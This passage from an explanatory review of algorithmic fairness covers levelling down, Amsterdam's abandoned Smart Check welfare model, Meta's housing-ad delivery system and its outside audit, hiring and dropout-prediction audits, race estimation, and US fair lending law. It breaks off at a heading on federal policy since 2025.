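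These gains came from better information, with no fairness constraint. Smith and colleagues note that current assessments are poor enough to improve on both measures, and that a trade-off might appear if assessments were already very good. Accuracy can also improve while fairness worsens. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appeal against their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals that correct overvalued expensive homes make assessments more accurate overall but shift the tax burden towards cheaper homes.

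### Levelling down

A fairness gap and an accuracy figure do not show who gained or lost. The invented bank can reach demographic parity by taking loans away from group A, by giving more to group B, or by doing some of each. If it picks people at random, all three options have the same gap of zero and the same accuracy:

| | Loans in A | Loans in B | Accuracy | Good borrowers with loans | Defaulters with loans |
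|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 56 | 44 | 80.0% | 80 | 20 |
| Reject 12 more in A | 44 | 44 | 75.7% | 70 | 18 |
| Reject 6 in A, accept 6 in B | 50 | 50 | 75.7% | 76 | 24 |
| Accept 12 more in B | 56 | 56 | 75.7% | 82 | 30 |

In the second row, 12 people lose their loans and nobody in group B gets one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making a group worse off without helping anyone else.

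They illustrate the harm with an imagined system for predicting lung cancer. To add some numbers, suppose that 100 black and 100 white patients will develop the disease, and that the system flags 70 of the black patients and 85 of the white ones. Its operators first flag more borderline black patients, which raises the 70 to 78 but also leads to some unnecessary scans. The operators could then close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, but the system would miss seven more cancers and no black patient would benefit.

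Methods that maximise accuracy under a parity constraint tend to help one group and harm the other, because changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least and both groups have borderline cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, on Adult and German Credit. In both tests, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost, so neither shows parity reached with no gains at all. For a more extreme case, they cite computer vision research by Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

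They propose replacing equality with a minimum standard for each group. For example, a screening system might have to find at least 80% of future cancers among both black and white patients. Making one group worse off does not help meet such a standard. On the Adult training data, raising the minimum selection rate brought women up to the men's rate without reducing the men's, but it reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. A lower minimum gave women the same selection rate as demographic parity, left decisions about men unchanged, and reduced accuracy less.

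Somebody still has to choose the minimum, and a higher selection rate is not always a benefit. In the last row of the table, about 10 of the 12 additional borrowers would default. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down can serve a purpose. When same-sex couples sought the right to marry in Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled the law, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support.

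Minimum standards are also harder to apply when resources are limited. Goethals and colleagues prove that if an institution can select only a fixed number of people, and selecting more people from a group reduces the harm to that group, doing as much as possible for the worst-off group leads to equal harm in every group. If the bank has money for exactly 100 loans, every additional loan in group B means one fewer in group A. Of the three ways to reach parity in the table, only 50 loans for each group would then use the whole budget without exceeding it.

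## What happened when institutions tried to make real systems fair?

The results have been mixed. Amsterdam removed one bias from a welfare model in testing, then found the opposite bias when it used the model on real applicants. Meta reduced racial skew in who sees its housing adverts, but in an outside test the adverts reached fewer people for the same money. Such evidence is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is a lot of research on AI in employment and welfare services but comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use.

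Much of the rest of the evidence comes from reconstructed models and audits. A live trial shows what happened to real applicants in one place, but often not why. With a reconstructed model, researchers can try several methods on the same people, but nobody acts on the results. An audit measures the gaps that remain between groups, but usually can't show how large they would have been without the fairness method.

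### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

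Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose predictions staff can trace to individual inputs, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

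For its fairness metric, the city used the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, shows how much depended on that choice. These are its figures for the first version of the model:

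| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows and Dutch applicants in the last. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. If the city wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the groups would be equal on its metric, but it would be flagging 28% of the Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

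The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, and applicants faced no consequences. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

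The city tried to correct the model by applying reweighing, the 2012 method that gives training records different weights, to Western and non-Western nationality. The two groups' shares of wrongly flagged applicants became almost equal. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap on the last metric in the table grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

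The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer were among those who approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's objections led the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

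### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, though published accounts disagree about the months. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases worth investigating. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

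The excess of flags was probably due to a cut-off that was too low, which the city could have raised. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with, so a cut-off suited to the training cases would flag too many people in use.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighing does not control how many people the model will wrongly flag among new applicants, who may differ from the old ones. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model's rate of wrongly flagging people was 22% higher for women. If the rates were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, the difference could easily be noise, but if they were 30% and 36.6%, it would be too large to dismiss.

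The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain too. In the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. That would leave the city with only earlier human decisions for comparison. Lighthouse Reports also relied on totals that the city calculated, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

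In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

City staff drew different lessons from the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, though he accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model didn't discriminate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again, and that it may have been a mistake to start with one of the most complicated systems. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but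 has postponed it several times.

The city's public description of Smart Check, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. It still says that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and picks out cases better than staff do. The city wrote those claims before it had the pilot results.

Smart Check shows that a model can pass a careful fairness test on past applications and fail the same test a year or two later. It is only one model in one city, so its failure doesn't mean that welfare screening is bound to fail.

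### Meta's housing adverts

Meta's system for housing adverts had a better result. In 2022 the company settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers these adverts. Advertisers choose who may see an advert, but Meta's algorithms determine who actually sees it, and the two groups can differ a lot.

The settlement limits that difference. For each demographic group, Meta compares the share of an advert's views that went to the group with the group's share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many adverts of any kind each person saw in the past 30 days. The metric, which Meta calls variance, is

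variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and men receive 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% for gender, and 81% must meet the same limit for estimated race.

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta describe how the company does this. Adverts compete in an automatic auction each time a user is about to see one. As an advert runs, the system keeps measuring its variance and raises or lowers its bids to bring the audience closer to the target. It sets each bid using the advert's latest variance and a summary of the user's behaviour, not the user's race or gender. Meta calculates the variance for the whole audience,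 using race estimated from surnames and postcodes.

In a two-week trial on Meta's live system, the share of housing adverts above the 10% limit fell by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race. Simulations had predicted reductions of 92% and 68%. Meta then introduced the system it had tested for all housing adverts in the United States.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's system from outside by buying adverts. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They used adverts for other things, such as a hair product and university courses, because Meta requires real housing adverts to carry the label. They made this comparison 36 times, 18 for race and 18 for gender.

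Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, and with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less variance by gender to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

This is good evidence that the system changes who sees an advert, but weaker evidence that it hits the right target. Imana and colleagues had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated the target from the average audience of the adverts that ran with the system on. Those adverts were likely to look good because they were compared with their own average. The test does show that very different adverts ended up with similar audiences.

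With the system in place, adverts also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests of an advert for the hair product, which Meta's algorithms would otherwise have shown mostly to black women, fewer people in both groups saw the advert. This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues warned about. The system's design may contribute to it, since according to Meta's 2023 description, a raised bid takes an advert to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, while a lowered bid sends it to the bottom about 85% of the time. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

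The settlement has gaps as well. It counts views instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives every advert the same weight, however many views it gets. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though nobody has shown that it does. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, categories that Meta added voluntarily, variance stayed above 10%.

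Meta had some advantages over Amsterdam. Its metric depends only on who sees an advert, so Meta can calculate it without knowing who deserved to see the advert. It can also correct each advert while it is still running. Amsterdam set its weights once, from old cases, and could only learn whether it had wrongly flagged someone by investigating them.

### Hiring tools that pass in total and fail by job

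An audit can look reassuring if it pools decisions that institutions made separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants for employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Job applicants play pymetrics's online games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, and recommends applicants who score at least 0.5. The company tries to remove bias from every model before use. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training did constrain them to avoid adverse impact.

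Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the 80% rule that American regulators use. Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact where a group's recommendation rate was less than 80% of the most favoured group's and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. They found it against black applicants in 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%). About a quarter of all applications from black applicants went to those 82 positions.

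The total can hide this. Suppose 100 black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model recommends 70 of the black applicants and 50 of the white ones for a warehouse job, and 50 and 70 for a finance job. Each group gets 120 recommendations across the two jobs, yet both jobs fail the 80% test. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, uses a similar case. In the actual data, the disparities mostly didn't cancel out this way, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. The total mainly averaged bad results for some jobs with better results for others.

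If the models for the affected positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The true numbers are probably higher, because only 40% of applicants gave their race and the analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 did.

The records can't show whether the debiasing worked, because there are no comparable positions without it. Without debiasing, the gaps might have been much larger. The researchers also didn't check whether the games predict job performance. One plausible reason the disparities survived is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from those on whom pymetrics tested the model. Ding and colleagues similarly found that a model could meet demographic parity in one state and fail it in another.

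Auditing each position separately would still not show how often the same person is passed over for every position. Among people in these records who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An applicant's game results count for 330 days, so playing badly once can hurt many applications.

### Audits that go out of date

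Even a well-designed audit describes a system only as it was on a particular date. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, and the tool could change in that time. This matters more when an institution rents its model, because the provider can change it.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long such a result holds. Facchini asked language models from five providers to act as a venture capital fund and decide whether, and how much, to invest in a start-up. Each test kept the business pitch the same and changed only the founder's name and university. The tests ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

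Every model in every round gave more money to founders from elite universities. A year after the first round, the providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the test. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its bias towards elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its overall pattern of bias was significantly different.

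The newer models favoured the same founders as the models they replaced, but to different degrees. One favoured them when deciding whether to invest, while its predecessor had favoured them in the sum it invested. An auditor who measured only the sum could have concluded that the bias was gone. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they promised in both cases that Facchini could check.

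Only one model was available for the comparison under the same name, so the experiment shows that such a change can happen but not how often. No real fund made these decisions, and the university a founder attended is not a protected attribute in the usual sense. Even so, Facchini sensibly recommends that institutions repeat an audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year, and that providers label every response with the exact version that produced it.

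### Austria's model for job seekers

In 2018 Austria's public employment service began piloting AMAS, a model to help decide which job seekers should get support. People with a better than 66% chance of finding work soon would get less help because they were expected to manage without it. Critics objected that the published formula gave women and citizens of non-EU countries lower predicted chances, and in 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the system.

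In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure the algorithm's fairness on real people. They rebuilt the version for young adults from its published formula, applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, and reported results for the 30% they had set aside for testing.

The model's predictions were correct for 67% of them. Only about a third of them found work within the period, so a rule that predicted failure for everyone would have been correct about as often, and would have given everyone support. The model placed roughly 20 of the 200 or so people in the low-support group, and half of those 20 did not find work.

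The gender bias differed from what critics had expected. This version of the formula adds points for being a woman but subtracts more for women with children, with no such deduction for men with children. Women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be in the low-support group. The gap was the same among people who did not find work, so women were more likely to miss out on help they needed.

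Achterhold and colleagues then tried several mitigation methods. Most need a model that researchers can retrain, so the team also trained an ordinary model on the same data. Each gap in the table is the women's rate minus the men's, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in predicted success | Gap among people who found no work | Found no work but would have got less support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
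| Rebuilt AMAS | 67% | 19 | 19 | 7% |
| Rebuilt AMAS, adjusted for equalised odds | 64% | 2 | 4 | 11% |
| Newly trained model | 69% | 30 | 23 | 13% |
| New model, reweighing | 66% | 10 | 9 | 11% |
| New model, fair representations | 64% | 9 | 6 | 19% |
| New model, fairness constraint in training | 66% | 12 | 0 | 13% |
| New model, adjusted for equalised odds | 65% | 3 | 3 | 17% |

Every method narrowed the gaps but lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Achterhold and colleagues consider this loss tolerable and think such methods could help revise the system. But as the last column shows, adjusting AMAS for equalised odds nearly removed the gap between women and men while raising the share of people who wrongly lost support from 7% to 11%. Since women had made up nearly all of the original 7%, much of the new equality must have come from wrongly withholding support from men.

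These figures rest on very few people. The original 7% represents only nine or ten job seekers, so a few different cases in the test set could have changed the gap considerably. The rebuilt formula also simplifies what the employment service used, and the team did not test for bias by citizenship. The finding that AMAS predicted too poorly to be useful is more reliable than the ranking of the methods.

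### An Ontario college with a model it cannot change

Many institutions buy models that they are not allowed to alter. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what one such institution, a college in Ontario, could do. The college uses a commercial system to predict which new students will not complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early.

The researchers could not experiment on the commercial system, so they built a replica of the same general type from 168,550 student records and treated it as if they couldn't inspect or retrain it. They had no statistics from the real system to compare it with, so they don't claim that the two systems' predictions match. The college never used any of the six fairness methods the researchers tested.

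Each method changed some of the replica's predictions for 42,138 students in the test data, with separate runs for age, gender and residency (domestic or international):

| Method | Changed for age | Changed for gender | Changed for residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone, tuned for fairness | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Separate adjustment of scores in each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing borderline predictions | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
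| Reversing predictions with high "bias scores" | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Correcting predictions that seem to depend on group | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group thresholds that predict success for half of each group | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

Some methods did almost nothing, and others shifted errors from some students to others. The method based on bias scores is the clearest example of such a shift. Before it was applied, the replica recognised 96.6% of successful women and 93.1% of successful men. Afterwards it recognised over 99% of both, because it predicted success for nearly everyone. As a result, the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that a metric improves while the students affected by the errors are no better off.

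Two methods widened the gap they were meant to close. The replica had predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. Both methods required one group to be labelled disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions gave that label to the smaller group, international students. One method raised the international figure to 96%. The other raised it slightly and lowered the domestic figure to 71%.

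When the researchers told the methods to help the group with the lower rate instead, the second method cut the gap from 16 points to less than 9, but the first changed nothing. The problem was partly a setting that an attentive college could correct, and partly how the researchers had adapted one method to work without access to the model.

It is also unclear whether a higher rate is an advantage here, because advisers don't call students whom the model expects to succeed. The first method moved international students further ahead on the metric, but the share of struggling international students whom the replica missed rose from 56% to 77%. More of those who needed support would therefore have gone without it.

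The last method in the table equalised the groups, but it flagged about half of all students, and advisers can usually handle only 8% to 25%. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The method flagged too many students because of the target the researchers chose. If they had set the thresholds to predict success for 85% of each group, the college would have had to contact only 15%. The experiment shows how easily these methods go wrong in an institution that has little control over its model, but it does not show that well-chosen thresholds would fail.

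McConvey and colleagues planned to test a seventh method but could not run it. Its published version handles only two groups, while their data had four age groups and three gender categories. Even for residency, which has two groups, they estimated that the method would need months of computing and more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

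## What do organisations use, and what stops them from using more?

Many technology companies now test their models for unfairness, often with free toolkits, and American banks have run such tests for decades. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which show what the testing involves but not how common it is. Organisations that want to do more face several obstacles: too few trained staff, missing data on protected attributes, tools that don't suit their product, models they don't control, and legal limits on using race or sex.

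### Fairness tools in public code

Developers can choose from many free fairness tools. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) lists 62 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Thirty of them only measure bias, and the other 32 can also reduce it. Only 32% of the tools had been updated in the previous year.

In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for programs that rely on any of 13 fairness libraries. They found 1,885 candidates, but only 204 passed their checks, which removed programs that loaded a library without using it. Of these, 144 were tutorials or general experiments, and the other 60 applied a library to a specific problem, such as credit approval or the length of hospital stays.

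Fifty of the 60 used the libraries' basic functions, such as those that count false positives, and ten used a ready-made group metric. None used a metric for individuals or for combined groups such as older black women. Some of the 50 may not have measured fairness, because some of the basic functions only prepare data.

Fewer projects, about 22 of the 60 based on the paper's percentages, tried to reduce bias. In-processing was the most common approach and post-processing the least common, although the paper's text and table give different shares.

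These counts are weak evidence about companies, which keep most of their code private. Das and colleagues also left out applied projects with only one contributor, so tutorials make up a larger share of their sample than of GitHub as a whole. Banks may not use the programs on GitHub that predict credit risk.

### What practitioners report

Early interview studies found little routine testing. In several of them, including Holstein and colleagues' *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), which also used a survey, teams looked into bias only after outsiders had complained.

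*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them. Since 2023, studies have often described companies that use toolkits in their audits, have their own testing procedures and employ specialists in the subject.

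Part of this change may be due to who took part in the studies. As companies created specialist jobs, researchers had more specialists to interview, and specialists are the most likely to run fairness tests. Most of the studies also rely on what people say about their own work, and only three observed practitioners on the job. Only nine included anyone from Asia.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) covers a broader mix of people, and its findings are less encouraging. It reports interviews with 26 people from several continents, including some academics. Seven said they tried to make their data fairer, two worked on the model, and only three used explicit fairness metrics. Ten reported problems with the quality of their data or with how well it represented people.

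Practitioners have asked for much the same help for years. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises three earlier interview studies. One, with 20 practitioners, found a need for toolkits that fit more easily into daily work. In another, the 11 interviewees wanted toolkits to explain the fairness concepts behind them. In the third, 33 people from ten teams at three organisations had trouble choosing metrics, preparing data and involving the people affected.

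Researchers have met some of these requests. Practitioners told several research teams that toolkits had saved them from writing everything themselves. But more than 100 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review found existing guidance or tools too general for the work at hand, and only 19 proposed something designed for a particular product, field or stage of development. Toolkits also concentrate on a model's predictions and offer little help with earlier steps, such as exploring the data or choosing which columns to use.

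The most common complaints are about people and time. More than 120 of the studies report that practitioners lack training, and more than 120 report that companies give fairness work low priority. Teams often have to fit tests into a product's launch schedule, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Small companies struggle more because few of them have specialist staff.

Lack of training also leads to mistakes. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the sex column, which data-mining researchers had shown in 2008 to be inadequate. In another, many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.

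### Finding out who belongs to which group

A bank can't compare selection rates by race if it doesn't know its applicants' race. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside suppliers and regulators about how American lenders test for discrimination. Lenders generally have self-reported race only for mortgages, where applicants may disclose it. For other loans, they may ask applicants their race but usually estimate it instead.

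The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are black and 40% are white, and a white person is twice as likely as a black person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood of living there gives 0.6 × 1 for black and 0.4 × 2 for white, so the applicant has a 0.6/1.4, or 43%, chance of being black.

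Wrong guesses about people's groups distort the measured gap. The invented bank selects 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points. If it put 20 of every 100 people in the wrong group, and these errors were unrelated to its decisions, it would measure rates of 53.6% and 46.4%, a gap of only 7.2 points. Real errors may depend on things that also affect lending, such as where people live, and could then make a gap look smaller or larger.

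The federal regulator accepted this method, which made testing by race possible but also gave lenders a reason not to ask people their race directly. Nothing comparable exists for most other protected attributes, such as disability. One engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers more attributes.

European organisations face a different legal problem, because data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes an exception. As published in 2024, it lets developers of high-risk systems process such data where "strictly necessary for the purpose of ensuring bias detection and correction".

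An organisation that is allowed to use sensitive data to check for discrimination may still not have that data. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, most of them data scientists at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, point out in *Fair Enough?* (2023) that an employer cannot check for discrimination by religion or political opinion if its application form never asked about them. They cite other researchers who expect most people to be reluctant to answer such questions.

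It is also unclear which attributes a European bank should check. The EU's equality directives prohibit discrimination based on race and sex in access to goods and services, but cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. The European Commission's 2021 proposal to revise the consumer credit rules refers instead to the much longer list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list includes political opinion, which banks don't normally record. It also includes property, and banks can hardly avoid considering that when they lend.

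### Tools that assume a simpler problem

Most toolkits assume that a model sorts people into two classes and that the user knows which fairness metric to apply. Of the 62 tools that Mim and colleagues found, 52 handle classification, while only ten handle language models or other text analysis. Practitioners who build chatbots told researchers that they needed to assess whole conversations for problems such as an inappropriate tone or emotional manipulation. People who work on recommendation systems needed metrics for who gets seen and for how recommendations affect later data.

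Choosing a metric can be hard even for a simple loan model. IBM's AI Fairness 360, the most popular library in Das and colleagues' study, offers about 70. Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 bug reports, questions and comments posted about the 13 libraries. Users reported faults and installation problems, but they also asked what fairness meant in their case and which method to use.

Many published algorithms also handle only two groups at a time. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders have to consider a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups. Narrowing the gap for one of these groups can widen it for another. Theorists have studied this problem at length, but Black and colleagues found that their work had not produced tools that practitioners could readily use.

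### Models that somebody else controls

An organisation that rents or buys a model often can't retrain it or see what data it was trained on, as with the Ontario college's dropout predictor. Deng and colleagues report that pre-trained general models make this worse, because companies that build products on them know little about the original data and have little control over it. US fair lending law leaves a related gap, because it applies to companies that lend money but not to those that only sell credit scores.

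Independent audits can partly make up for this, but in much of the world they hardly exist. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, looked for audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, or roughly 10 to 15 by their strictest definition, and no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, other researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

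Some audits remain secret, and some authorities refuse auditors access. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, examined a Latin American government's model that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. It found that the model mainly detected poverty and often scored children from groups missing from its training data. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. In the Indian state of Telangana, the authorities refused Amnesty International access to a welfare system it wanted to audit.

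Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, and want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. They are auditors themselves, so they would benefit from such a rule. Their count of audits depends on what one calls an audit, and their list of cases includes two unreleased reports of their own. But even if they missed a few dozen audits, the total would be small compared with the number of systems in use.

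### Why US law makes group thresholds risky

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means making a decision based on a protected attribute, for example by rejecting people because they are black. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, without a sufficient business reason. The Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages, prohibits both. Courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers credit in general, as prohibiting both too.

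Suppose the invented bank approves everyone who scores above 70%, and group B's selection rate is 79% of group A's. Nobody's group affects the decision, so this is not disparate treatment, but it could be disparate impact. The bank would have to show that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. If the bank lowered the threshold to 65% for group B alone, the selection rates would move closer together. But it would then approve an applicant from group B who scored 67% and reject one from group A with the same score, which would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment.

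The same problem arises in hiring. In 1991 Congress banned ranking test-takers only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice that has much the same effect as setting separate thresholds. The ban also covers separate cut-off scores. American lenders and employers can therefore hardly use the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

Many lenders keep protected attributes out of model development. The people who build the model never see data on race, and a separate team tests the result. At one company, the builders weren't allowed to see the test results. The testers would tell them to change the model, but not what was wrong with it. Several participants found this so inefficient or frustrating that they complained at length, and some changed jobs because of it.

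Another institution gives its model builders an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. The institution limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could work out which changes favoured which group, and so use race indirectly.

Black and colleagues argue that the law doesn't require so much caution. They distinguish between using race to decide about an applicant and using it during development to find a less discriminatory model. But a lender that fears a lawsuit has little reason to test that distinction in court.

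### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders' main alternative is to look for another model that predicts about as well but has a smaller gap between groups. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. The lender still applies the same model and threshold to every applicant, and uses data on race or sex only to compare finished models.

Most of the lenders in the interviews search by removing one column at a time. They retrain the model without that column, measure how the gap and the model's performance change, then put the column back and try the next. Several participants called this method outdated, and it works poorly when other columns contain the same information.

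A few lenders search much more widely. They train thousands of models with different columns and settings, discard those that perform more than 1% or 2% worse than the original, and pick the one with the smallest gap. Suppose the invented bank's search produced these candidates:

| Model | Accuracy | Selected in A | Selected in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |
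| Candidate 1 | 79.8% | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| Candidate 2 | 79.0% | 52% | 47% | 0.90 |
| Candidate 3 | 76.5% | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |

A bank that refuses any loss of accuracy keeps the original model. If it accepts a loss of one percentage point, it chooses candidate 2. It can choose candidate 3 only if it accepts a loss of at least 3.5 points. The bank should then test its choice on new data, because the smallest gap among thousands of models is probably small partly by luck.

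How much performance loss a lender will tolerate therefore matters as much as the search for alternative models, and regulators never set a limit. Some model builders rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. Participants found this inconsistent, because the same lenders might let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Business managers usually make the final decision, and can keep the original model if they accept the legal risk.

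Some lenders do even less. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could defend the models as standard practice. Others search mainly to have something to show the regulator. The interviews covered 35 participants, none from smaller lenders, so they are not enough to establish how common these habits are. But they show that decades of legal duty have led to specialist teams and regular tests without an agreed way to run those tests.

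### Federal policy since 2025

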